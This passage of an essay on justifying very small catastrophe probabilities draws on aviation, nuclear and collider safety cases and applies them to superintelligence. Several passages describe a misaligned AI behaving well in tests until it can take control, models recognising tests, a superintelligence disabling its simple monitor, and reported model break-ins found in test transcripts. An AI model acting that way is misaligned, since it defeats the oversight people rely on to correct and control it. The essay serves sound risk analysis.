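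The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international team of aviation experts, notes that Boeing also chose to follow the industry's guidelines for development assurance. But the team found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents that went to the FAA. Boeing had reused assumptions from an earlier aircraft and did not update some of the safety documents when it extended MCAS to lower speeds. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing, overseen by an FAA office of 45 people.

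Better development assurance might therefore have caught the error, and the team thought more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But regulators would have had no failure rate from which to estimate beforehand how likely Boeing was to make such a mistake.

Chance still affected which aircraft crashed. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was misaligned by about 21 degrees, probably because of a mistake at a repair shop. The sensor on the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft began giving false readings just after takeoff. Every MAX had the design error, but it did no harm until a faulty sensor triggered it.

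### Which kind of failure an AI catastrophe would be

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers that developers produce by training. A company runs many copies of the same file, so every copy has the dispositions that training produced, including any flaws, and one copy is a poor backup for another. Such a flaw resembles an error in requirements if developers rewarded the wrong behaviour, but is closer to an implementation error if they rewarded the right behaviour and the model acquired a different aim that happened to earn the same reward.

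A mild example occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The company withdrew it within days. The fault was in the trained model, so it affected users everywhere, and they noticed quickly because ordinary conversations triggered it.

Some AI failures are arguably random too, because language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same request can lead to different actions. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its 2026 incident, it could measure how often each model attacked. Rare inputs add more variation, much as faulty sensors did for the MAX. In principle, developers can estimate such failure rates by running a model many times.

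However, a flaw shared by every copy of a model can make a catastrophe nearly certain, even though its timing is random. Suppose each copy has a one in a billion chance of doing something catastrophic on each task. Developers who test the model on a million tasks have only a 0.1% chance of seeing this happen. If the company then runs a million copies, each doing a thousand tasks a day, that makes a billion tasks a day, and the chance of a catastrophe is 63% on the first day and over 99.9% within a week.

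This example assumes that one bad action is enough and that nobody can stop it, but a single copy acting alone might well fail. The possibility that worries Yudkowsky most involves hardly any randomness, because a misaligned system would behave well until it could take control. Its probability of failure per task would therefore be close to zero in every test and close to one once it could take control. Copies with the same aim might then all act at once.

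An irreversible AI catastrophe would therefore probably be mainly a design error, with chance affecting what triggers it and when. This makes the record of past operation much less informative. Suppose a company makes a million copies of a system. In one case, each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing. In the other, there is a 1% chance that all the copies share a fatal flaw.

| | Independent 1% chance for each copy | 1% chance of a flaw in every copy |
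|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Usual number of failures | 9,800 to 10,200 | none |
| Chance that no copy fails | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance of a failure in a test of 1,000 copies | over 99.99% | 1% |

The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but only independent failures show up reliably in a record. A company whose copies fail independently soon learns that the rate is about 1%, while a company with a 1% chance of a shared flaw will usually see a perfect record, just as it would if the system could not fail.

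The shared flaw in the table is easy to find because it makes every copy fail, so testing one copy would reveal it. A flaw that appears only under conditions missing from the tests is much harder to find. A million clean tests would provide almost no evidence about it, because they would all have left out the same conditions.

### Possible perfection

Littlewood and Rushby offer a way to reason about design errors without giving them a failure rate. Bev Littlewood had worked on the safety of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail at most once in a thousand demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that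 it had no design errors.

Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect system, in their sense, is one whose design will never cause a critical failure, however long it runs, though it may have other faults. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. If a test or proof uncovers a fault during the final assessment, the developers can no longer claim the system is perfect and have to replace all of it.

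A catastrophe from a design error requires both a flaw and something that triggers it. Hence:

P(catastrophe) = P(flaw) × P(catastrophe given the flaw)

Catastrophe without a flaw is impossible here by definition, so the probability of catastrophe is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance that a flaw leads to catastrophe. A 20% chance of a flaw and a 50% chance that it leads to catastrophe give a 10% risk, as do a 10% chance of a flaw and certain catastrophe if there is one. Two people can therefore agree on a 10% risk from superintelligence and still disagree about what would help most. Better alignment methods reduce the chance of a flaw, while containment and monitoring reduce the chance that a flaw leads to catastrophe.

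The formula also gives different results over a long period. Two systems can both start with a failure risk of one in 10,000 per year. In the first, that rate is constant. The second has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would cause failure at a rate of 1% per year.

| Period | Constant failure rate | Possibly perfect system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 years | 9.5% | 1.0% |
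| 10,000 years | 63% | 1.0% |

The total risk of a possibly perfect system is at most the chance that it has a flaw. Russell's plane that never lands would eventually crash if its failure rate were constant, so this model is more hopeful. But it applies only while the design stays the same, and a superintelligence that rewrote itself could introduce a new flaw each time.

#### Adding a second system

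The protection provided by a backup such as Sizewell's can't be calculated by simply multiplying the two systems' failure rates. If two complex systems each fail once in a thousand demands, they can't be assumed to fail together only once in a million. In experiments with independently written programs, some demands were harder than others and tended to cause both programs to fail.

Littlewood and Rushby get around this by multiplying the chance that the complex system fails on a demand by the chance that the simple system is imperfect. A hard demand makes the complex system more likely to fail, but it cannot change whether the simple one contains a flaw. They assume pessimistically that a simple system with a flaw fails whenever the complex one does. They then add C, the chance of a mistake common to both, such as a misunderstanding of what safety requires:

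P(both fail) ≤ C + P(complex system fails) × P(simple system has a flaw)

In their cautious example, the probability of failure per demand is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or two in 100,000. If engineers could justify 10⁻⁴ for each system, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C, the 10⁻⁵ allowed for mistakes common to both systems. Assessors of British nuclear plants commonly refuse to accept a value of C below about that level, however good the evidence looks.

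A further difficulty is that evidence against one system can reasonably make an assessor more doubtful about the other, for instance if it suggests that the developers misunderstood the requirements. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) distinguish this dependence between the assessor's beliefs about the two systems from dependence between the failures themselves, which the formula handles.

A shared mistake of this sort affected an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two of its four engines stopped, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfers could no longer send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged when the aircraft would need this backup. The crew landed safely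 in Amsterdam.

The same approach for AI would pair a powerful system with a simple monitor that can shut it down. The software at Sizewell had no means or motive to disable the hard-wired system, but a misaligned superintelligence might have both the means and the motive to disable its monitor. The failure of the complex system would then cause the failure of the simple one. The probability of this belongs in C, and it could easily be the largest number in the calculation.

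Even without an adversary, the available estimates are far above Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could credibly put the chance of a flaw between one in 100 and one in 10,000 for suitable, thoroughly checked software. Even the lower figure is 10,000 times the limit, so the rest of the reduction would have to come from making a flaw unlikely to cause catastrophe. These estimates are also for software simple enough to analyse in full, which nobody can yet do for a large AI model.

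### Frequency, credence and reference classes

The meaning of a 1% chance of a flaw isn't obvious, since a finished program either has the flaw or doesn't. Littlewood and Rushby separate "uncertainty in the world" from "uncertainty about the world". The next toss of a coin is uncertain in the first sense, even to someone who knows the coin is fair. Someone who isn't sure whether it is fair also has the second kind of uncertainty, which they can reduce by tossing the coin many times.

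Unlike an observed frequency, a credence can apply to a single case. Once developers have trained an AI model, it either has a fatal flaw or it doesn't, and a 1% credence that it does reflects the doubt their evidence leaves.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating a program as a random choice from all the programs that might have resulted from the same problem and development process. The chance that it has a flaw is then the fraction of those programs that have one. This gives the number a clear meaning, but nobody can inspect the unwritten programs, so assessors have to rely on credences.

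The series also depends on what counts as the same process. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. For an Englishman with tuberculosis, the first figure suggests staying away and the second suggests going. Figures for English people with tuberculosis would be better, but there may be very few such people to count.

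The difficulty is worse for superintelligence because the most relevant reference class, transitions to superintelligence, has no completed members. The AI models that companies have trained so far have not caused extinction, but they were not capable of it. Species that met a more intelligent competitor often did badly, but they had not designed that competitor. The choice of reference class accounts for much of the spread in Freitas-Groff's estimates.

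A forecaster can still have good reasons for a credence by combining several reference classes and adjusting for known differences. Evidence about how AI systems work should count for more than a loose historical parallel. But two careful forecasters can make these adjustments differently and end up with different credences.

### The Trinity test

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to judge a single case of this kind. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe examined the idea and found it extremely implausible. The physicists tested the bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, in the Trinity test.

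People often say that Manhattan Project scientists calculated the chance of igniting the atmosphere as just under three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation gave slightly less. The figure was therefore mainly a limit on acceptable risk, as Buck paraphrased it 14 years after the test. In his 1956 memoir, Compton had described a different standard, requiring a firm conclusion that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea.

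The physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe replied in the same magazine that no such probability had ever existed: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

The technical work supports Bethe's account of where the number came from. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation. A reaction can spread only if it produces more energy than it loses. They found that the losses were larger at every temperature, by a factor of at least 1.6 even on pessimistic assumptions. Such a calculation gives a safety margin. To get from that to a probability of three in a million, somebody would have to estimate how likely the calculation was to be wrong, and by how much, and there is no sign that anybody did.

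Bethe was also right if probability means frequency. The laws of physics are the same for every bomb, so if one bomb of this type can't ignite the atmosphere, a million can't either. But this doesn't settle how confident the physicists should have been before the test. They could have made a mistake, and the 1946 report recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

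The formula for possible perfection also applies here, with the calculation in place of the software. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the calculation contained a serious mistake, and a one in 1,000 chance that the atmosphere would ignite if it did. The physicists' credence in ignition should then have been one in 100,000, about three times Compton's reported limit of three in a million. If the second probability was one in 10,000, their credence should have been one in a million, which is within the limit. Both inputs are invented, but they show that a justified credence could have been above or below the limit, depending on judgements that nobody recorded.

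Past mistakes don't settle the matter either. In 1954 American weapons designers assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It did react, and the bomb, Castle Bravo, was two and a half times as powerful as predicted. If the reference class is calculations about new nuclear weapons, this is a worrying precedent. But Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict an exact yield, whereas the atmospheric calculation only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and it used pessimistic assumptions where data were missing.

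The physicists were therefore justified in believing that ignition was very unlikely, but they had little support for certainty or for a figure as exact as three in a million. AI researchers are in a weaker position. They have no equation that compares what would cause a catastrophe with what would prevent it, and an estimate of 10% is over 30,000 times Compton's reported limit. That 10% may express uncertainty about whether a catastrophe is nearly certain or nearly impossible for a given design. A good theory of how training produces an AI's aims could show which, much as Bethe's work did for the atmosphere.

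## What evidence can support a very small probability

A system that has run for years without failing is probably fairly safe, and a longer record is evidence of a lower failure rate. Showing that the rate is as low as one in a billion per hour would take such a long record that engineers must rely mostly on other evidence.

### How long a test would take

If a system has a constant failure rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is exp(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a system with a rate of λ would get through it only 5% of the time:

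exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

The test must therefore last 3/λ hours without a failure. For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. For 99% confidence, the factor is 4.6 instead of 3. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but all the world's airliners fly only about 90 million hours a year. They would need more than 30 years to finish it, even if they all carried the same software and nobody changed it.

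In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would wait 114 years.

Engineers can try to shorten the testing by extrapolating from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Engineers can also write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs, but they then need to know how often the versions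 fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers had to either accept a requirement loose enough to test or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if engineers know only that a system has run for t hours without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running for another t hours. (If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, the chance of lasting another s hours is t/(t + s).) By this formula, a system would have to run for a billion hours without failing before its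 chance of failing in the next hour fell to one in a billion.

In *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, the critic Jones (2025) calls the 1993 article "essentially a position paper" with some back-of-the-envelope calculations. The description is fair, but the calculations are correct. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) considered their basic message still valid. They denied having set a universal limit, though people often credited them with one of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They also thought that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about whether a test was realistic and caught every failure had become more important.

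This applies even more to AI, because a company that runs a million copies of a model accumulates three billion hours in about four months. But the calculation is valid only under strict conditions, which *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists. Future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, and every failure must have been detected. Ladkin describes software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. No amount of testing without a jammer would have revealed the dependence.

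AI companies cannot assume perfect detection either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three break-ins but missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million. The second rate is presumably lower because the model had no opportunity to break into anything in many of those transcripts, so it doesn't show that the system is very safe.

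Showing with 95% confidence that an event's chance of failure is below p takes about 3/p attempts without a failure, just as showing that a failure rate is below λ per hour takes about 3/λ hours without one. To show by trial alone that a transition to superintelligence has less than a one in 100 million chance of ending in catastrophe, people would need about 300 million successful transitions and no catastrophes. One successful transition would show, at the same confidence level, only that the chance had been below 95%.

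### What prior confidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before it runs, such as how carefully its developers worked. Bayesian inference can combine this prior knowledge with the operating record, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and experts find it hard to give even one or two. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the expert provides very little of this information, and the analysis makes worst-case assumptions about the rest.

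In the version by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, an expert states one belief: with confidence 1 − x, the probability of failure per demand is below y. The doubt x is the chance that this claim is wrong. Before the system has run, the worst case consistent with this belief is that it fails with probability y if the claim is right, and always fails if the claim is wrong:

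P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − x)y + x ≈ x + y

An expert who wants to rely on a failure probability of one in 1,000 must be 99.91% confident that the true figure is below one in 10,000, because the remaining 0.09% of doubt is added in full to the probability of failure.

Successful operation helps quickly, because a system that always failed would have failed by now. After n demands without failure, the worst remaining possibility is a failure probability about 1/n higher than y, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the system could have been lucky so far. For small x, the exact formula simplifies to roughly:

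P(failure on the next demand) ≤ y + x/(2.7n)

Suppose an expert is 99.9% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion demands.

| Demands without failure | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 730 million |

This expert needs a million demands to get close to one in a billion, whereas testing alone would take three billion. The difference comes entirely from the expert's 99.9% confidence, which might be hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was still little hard evidence of how well good engineering practice works.

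The worst case also never falls below y, however long the record, unless the expert gives some probability to the system having no dangerous faults at all, the "possible perfection" that Littlewood and Rushby proposed. An expert who is 90% confident of perfection, and says nothing about the other 10%, gets a bound of about four in 100,000 after a thousand demands and four in 100 million after a million. Bishop and his co-authors think experts would be more comfortable arguing that a simple system is perfect than that a complex one fails extremely rarely.

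For the transition, however, n is zero, so the expert's doubt makes up most of the bound. To put the risk below one in 100 million, the expert would have to be more than 99.999999% sure of the underlying claim.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, applies the same reasoning to a newly certified airliner. Suppose 90% of new models have at most a one in ten million chance of an accident per flight, but 10% turn out much worse, at one in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which kind they are boarding faces a risk of about one in 1,000:

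0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

These numbers are illustrative, and one in 100 is pessimistic. Even the 737 MAX crashed only twice in about 500,000 flights. If the bad models crashed at that rate, the risk would be about one in two million, still five times the certified figure.

Strigini sees value in what he calls backup claims, which state how bad things could be if the main claim is wrong. If other evidence showed that even the bad models crash at most once in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. A backup claim is most useful before there is much of a record, so it would matter a great deal for a one-time transition to superintelligence, provided that whatever made the main claim wrong did not also make the backup wrong.

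### When the system or its conditions change

All these formulas assume that the next demand is like the previous ones. A software update or new surroundings may change the failure probability, and the old record is then evidence about a system or situation that no longer exists.

Engineers can sometimes reuse part of the evidence they gathered before conditions changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city in winter and now has to drive there in summer. It assumes an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because it brings fewer hazards such as rain and darkness. In its example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 in summer. More winter driving soon stops helping, because it can't remove the assessor's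 doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

The analysis keeps the car's software fixed and leaves changes to the system for future work. A new AI model changes the system and often the conditions it operates in, since people give more capable models harder tasks and more access. The method also needs some confidence that the new situation is no worse than the old one, which is exactly what is in dispute for a model that is more capable of causing harm.

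Another remedy is to release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises confidence bootstrapping, which makes each stage of a self-driving car's deployment depend on the evidence from safe driving so far. This limits the harm while there is little evidence. AI companies can release models this way too, but staged release protects people only while a failure would be small enough to survive.

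A perfect test record can eventually reduce confidence in a system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines an assessor who suspects that the tests may not be independent. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's conservative confidence rises, peaks and then declines towards zero. A very long run of passes could mean that the system is reliable, or that every test was in effect the same test. An AI model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would produce such a run.

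### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

AI companies have begun to publish arguments that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case on misalignment into eight claims. Some concern ability, such as the claim that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. Others concern aims, such as the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". A third group concerns monitoring and other safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

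This resembles a main claim with backups, which is better than relying on any single claim. But part of the support comes from experience with earlier models, which makes hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones only if the new models are no worse. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The eight claims use words such as "low" and "unlikely", so they are hard to compare with a limit like one in 100 million. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for this risk rose from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

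In October, three METR researchers reviewed the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight, since they relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

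The low rating rests on the model's limited capability. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, so this is a strong argument for safety as long as capability stays limited. By definition, it fails for superintelligence, so today's low risk is almost no evidence that the risk will be low at the transition.

It is becoming harder to show that even current models have limited capabilities. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged the model probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the existing trend. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) rated the catastrophic risk from July's models as low, but found it plausible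 that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Where there is no useful record, people have to rely on an argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the argument may be mistaken. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then:

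P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an argument concludes that the risk is one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The total is:

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The risk is about 10,000 times higher than the probability the argument gives, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Refining the argument until it gave one in a trillion would make no practical difference to the risk.

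Ord and his co-authors used retractions of scientific papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Ord and his co-authors treated this as closer to a minimum, since journals never retract many seriously flawed papers. The comparison is loose because some retractions are for fraud, and a safety report on a famous experiment gets far more attention than an ordinary paper. But a flaw rate as low as one in a million would still be hard to justify.

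A flaw can be in the theory, in the simplified model of the situation or in the calculation. In 1862 the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 million and 400 million years old. Its true age is about 4.5 billion years. Rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because the flaw was in his model, which treated the Earth as a solid ball losing heat by conduction.

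The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. A bad argument for safety doesn't make an activity dangerous. If somebody gave a faulty proof that toasting bread cannot destroy the Earth, people would reasonably keep making toast. The right number depends on how risky people would think the activity was without the argument. The 1% in the example is only an assumption.

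This number is uncomfortably high for superintelligence. Suppose the risk without a sound safety argument is 10%, in line with several of the estimates from AI companies. An argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed could reduce the risk only to about one in 10,000. To get below one in 100 million, the chance of a flaw would have to be less than one in ten million. Several arguments could reduce the risk further than one could, but only if they did not share a mistake, and nobody has yet produced even one that experts generally accept.

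### Particle colliders

The best-documented attempt to show that a new experiment would not destroy the world began in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. RHIC was going to collide gold nuclei at record energies, and some people worried that this might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which might convert everything it touched into strange matter.

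Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the danger. They gave theoretical reasons why a dangerous strangelet was very unlikely. They also pointed out that the Moon has survived more than four billion years of cosmic rays. These rays include fast-moving heavy nuclei, and some have at least as much energy as RHIC would produce.

RHIC's collisions differ from those of cosmic rays hitting the Moon, because RHIC's nuclei meet head-on and what they produce may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the products keep moving at great speed, and a strangelet might break up before doing any harm. Three physicists working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually fall into stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few such explosions for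 this to be common. The physicists concluded that the risk from RHIC was below two in 100 million. On the least favourable assumptions in the Brookhaven review, the bound was weaker, at about one in 100,000.

Both figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The Brookhaven reviewers thought theory ruled out a catastrophe, regardless of the limits of the record. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that nobody had justified treating such bounds as low enough, and proposed a much stricter criterion.

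The natural record is longer for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN started up in 2008. A safety group estimated that cosmic rays had already reproduced the LHC's entire planned programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and 10³¹ times in the visible universe. With the factor of three applied, the Earth's survival alone would limit the risk to about three in 100,000. If every star is a fair test, the rest of the universe would lower that limit to about three in 10³¹.

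Black holes were the difficult case because a microscopic one made by a cosmic ray would probably pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made by the LHC might stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Some of these stars have survived for a very long time, so black holes that could consume the Earth in any relevant time must either not form or not grow as feared. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga replied that a slowly evaporating black hole might still give off dangerous radiation. Giddings and Mangano answered that he had used his equations inconsistently.

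The reasons for dismissing the danger from black holes had changed twice by then. In 1999 physicists said that colliders had far too little energy to make them. New theories with extra dimensions then suggested that the LHC might make them, and a 2003 safety study relied on black holes evaporating at once, which nobody has observed. The 2008 analysis did not depend on evaporation. This history supports Ord and his co-authors, because the earlier arguments were less secure than they looked. But the conclusion survived each time, so a flaw in an argument for safety does not necessarily mean there is danger.

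Another difficulty is that nobody can observe their own extinction. If a collision could make empty space collapse into a different state, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and leave no witnesses, so the Earth's survival would prove little. In *Nature* in 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom instead used evidence from when the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculated with high confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike less than once in a billion years. Evidence from white dwarfs avoids the problem, because astronomers would still be around to notice if distant ones were missing.

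Even so, the answer depends on a judgement about how large the risk would be if the cosmic-ray argument were flawed. If there were a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and a one in a million risk given a flaw, the total would be one in a billion, even with 10³¹ successful trials. Someone who put the risk given a flaw at 1% would get one in 100,000. Most physicists would probably find that absurdly high, but they would be relying on their general knowledge of physics rather than on the number of cosmic rays.

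### Whether superintelligence has a natural record

The cosmic-ray argument works because collisions at least as energetic as the collider's have happened many times in nature, in places where people can observe the results. There is no comparable evidence for superintelligence, because the AI models people have used billions of times were all weaker than a superintelligence would be. It is as if physicists had observed only cosmic-ray collisions less energetic than the collider's.

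If other civilisations had built superintelligences that spread from star to star, astronomers might notice, but so far they have seen none. This is some evidence that expanding superintelligences are rare nearby. It does not give a success rate for transitions, because it fits equally well with transitions that go safely and quietly, with AI that destroys its makers but does not spread, and with no other civilisation having got this far. In addition, if an expanding superintelligence had already reached the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it.

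### Setting a limit and showing that it is met

A government can still set a limit of one in 100 million, because a limit reflects how much risk people will accept. But people can show that a system meets the limit only if the available evidence is strong enough.

For decades, aviation regulators have accepted development assurance for software in place of a demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini oppose this and think that if the evidence falls short, regulators should refuse the system, admit that they are approving it with limited confidence, or openly set a looser requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk. Some people have nonetheless cited Littlewood and Strigini's work to defend the practice, on the grounds that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion anyway.

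Showing that a system *fails* a strict limit takes much less evidence than showing that it meets one. If well-informed people cannot honestly get their estimate below 1%, the system misses a limit of one in 100 million by a factor of at least a million, so a precise calculation is unnecessary. In 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a highly advanced AI. His own estimate was 90%.

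If a regulator requires proof that a risk is below a limit, and nobody can provide that proof, the limit works as a ban. Russell's demand that companies prove a risk below one in 100 million per year would have this effect today. That may be the right policy for superintelligence, but anyone who proposes such a limit should defend it as a ban, at least until somebody finds a new kind of evidence.

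A regulator can also state how confident it needs to be. After the licensing of Sizewell B, a British study group discussed requiring developers to be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", alongside the existing rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Sizewell had shown the need for this, because experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original requirement for its software, which was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. They reviewed the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler backup system was reliable enough to make up the difference. Later testing confirmed with high confidence that the software met the looser requirement.

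## Safety standards for single and irreversible events

Some engineering standards limit the probability of failure per event or over a whole period, rather than per hour. They limit the chance that a safety system fails when needed, that a nuclear weapon explodes in a crash, that a spacecraft contaminates Mars, or that buried waste leaks within 10,000 years. These limits are closer in form to a probability for a single transition than aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, which gives a total probability only after someone chooses a number of hours.

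### Probability of failure on demand

A reactor's emergency shutdown system does nothing most of the time, so its failures per hour matter less than whether it works when needed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, therefore uses two measures. For a safety function needed at most once a year, it uses the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the function fails when called on. For a function needed more often or continuously, it uses dangerous failures per hour.

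*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces both scales and the failure-free history that the standard suggests for each level, of which Level 4 is the strictest.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free history for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300,000 demands or 3 billion hours |
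| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30,000 demands or 300 million hours |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 demands or 30 million hours |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300 demands or 3 million hours |

The last column lists the amount of history sufficient to show that a function meets the strict end of its band. Ladkin lists a tenth of that amount, which is enough for the lax end.

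The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000. Since a year has almost 9,000 hours, they roughly agree for a function needed once a year. If the transition happens only once, the probability of failure on demand is the whole risk. The on-demand scale stops at one in 100,000, which is a thousand times looser than Russell's limit for a single year.

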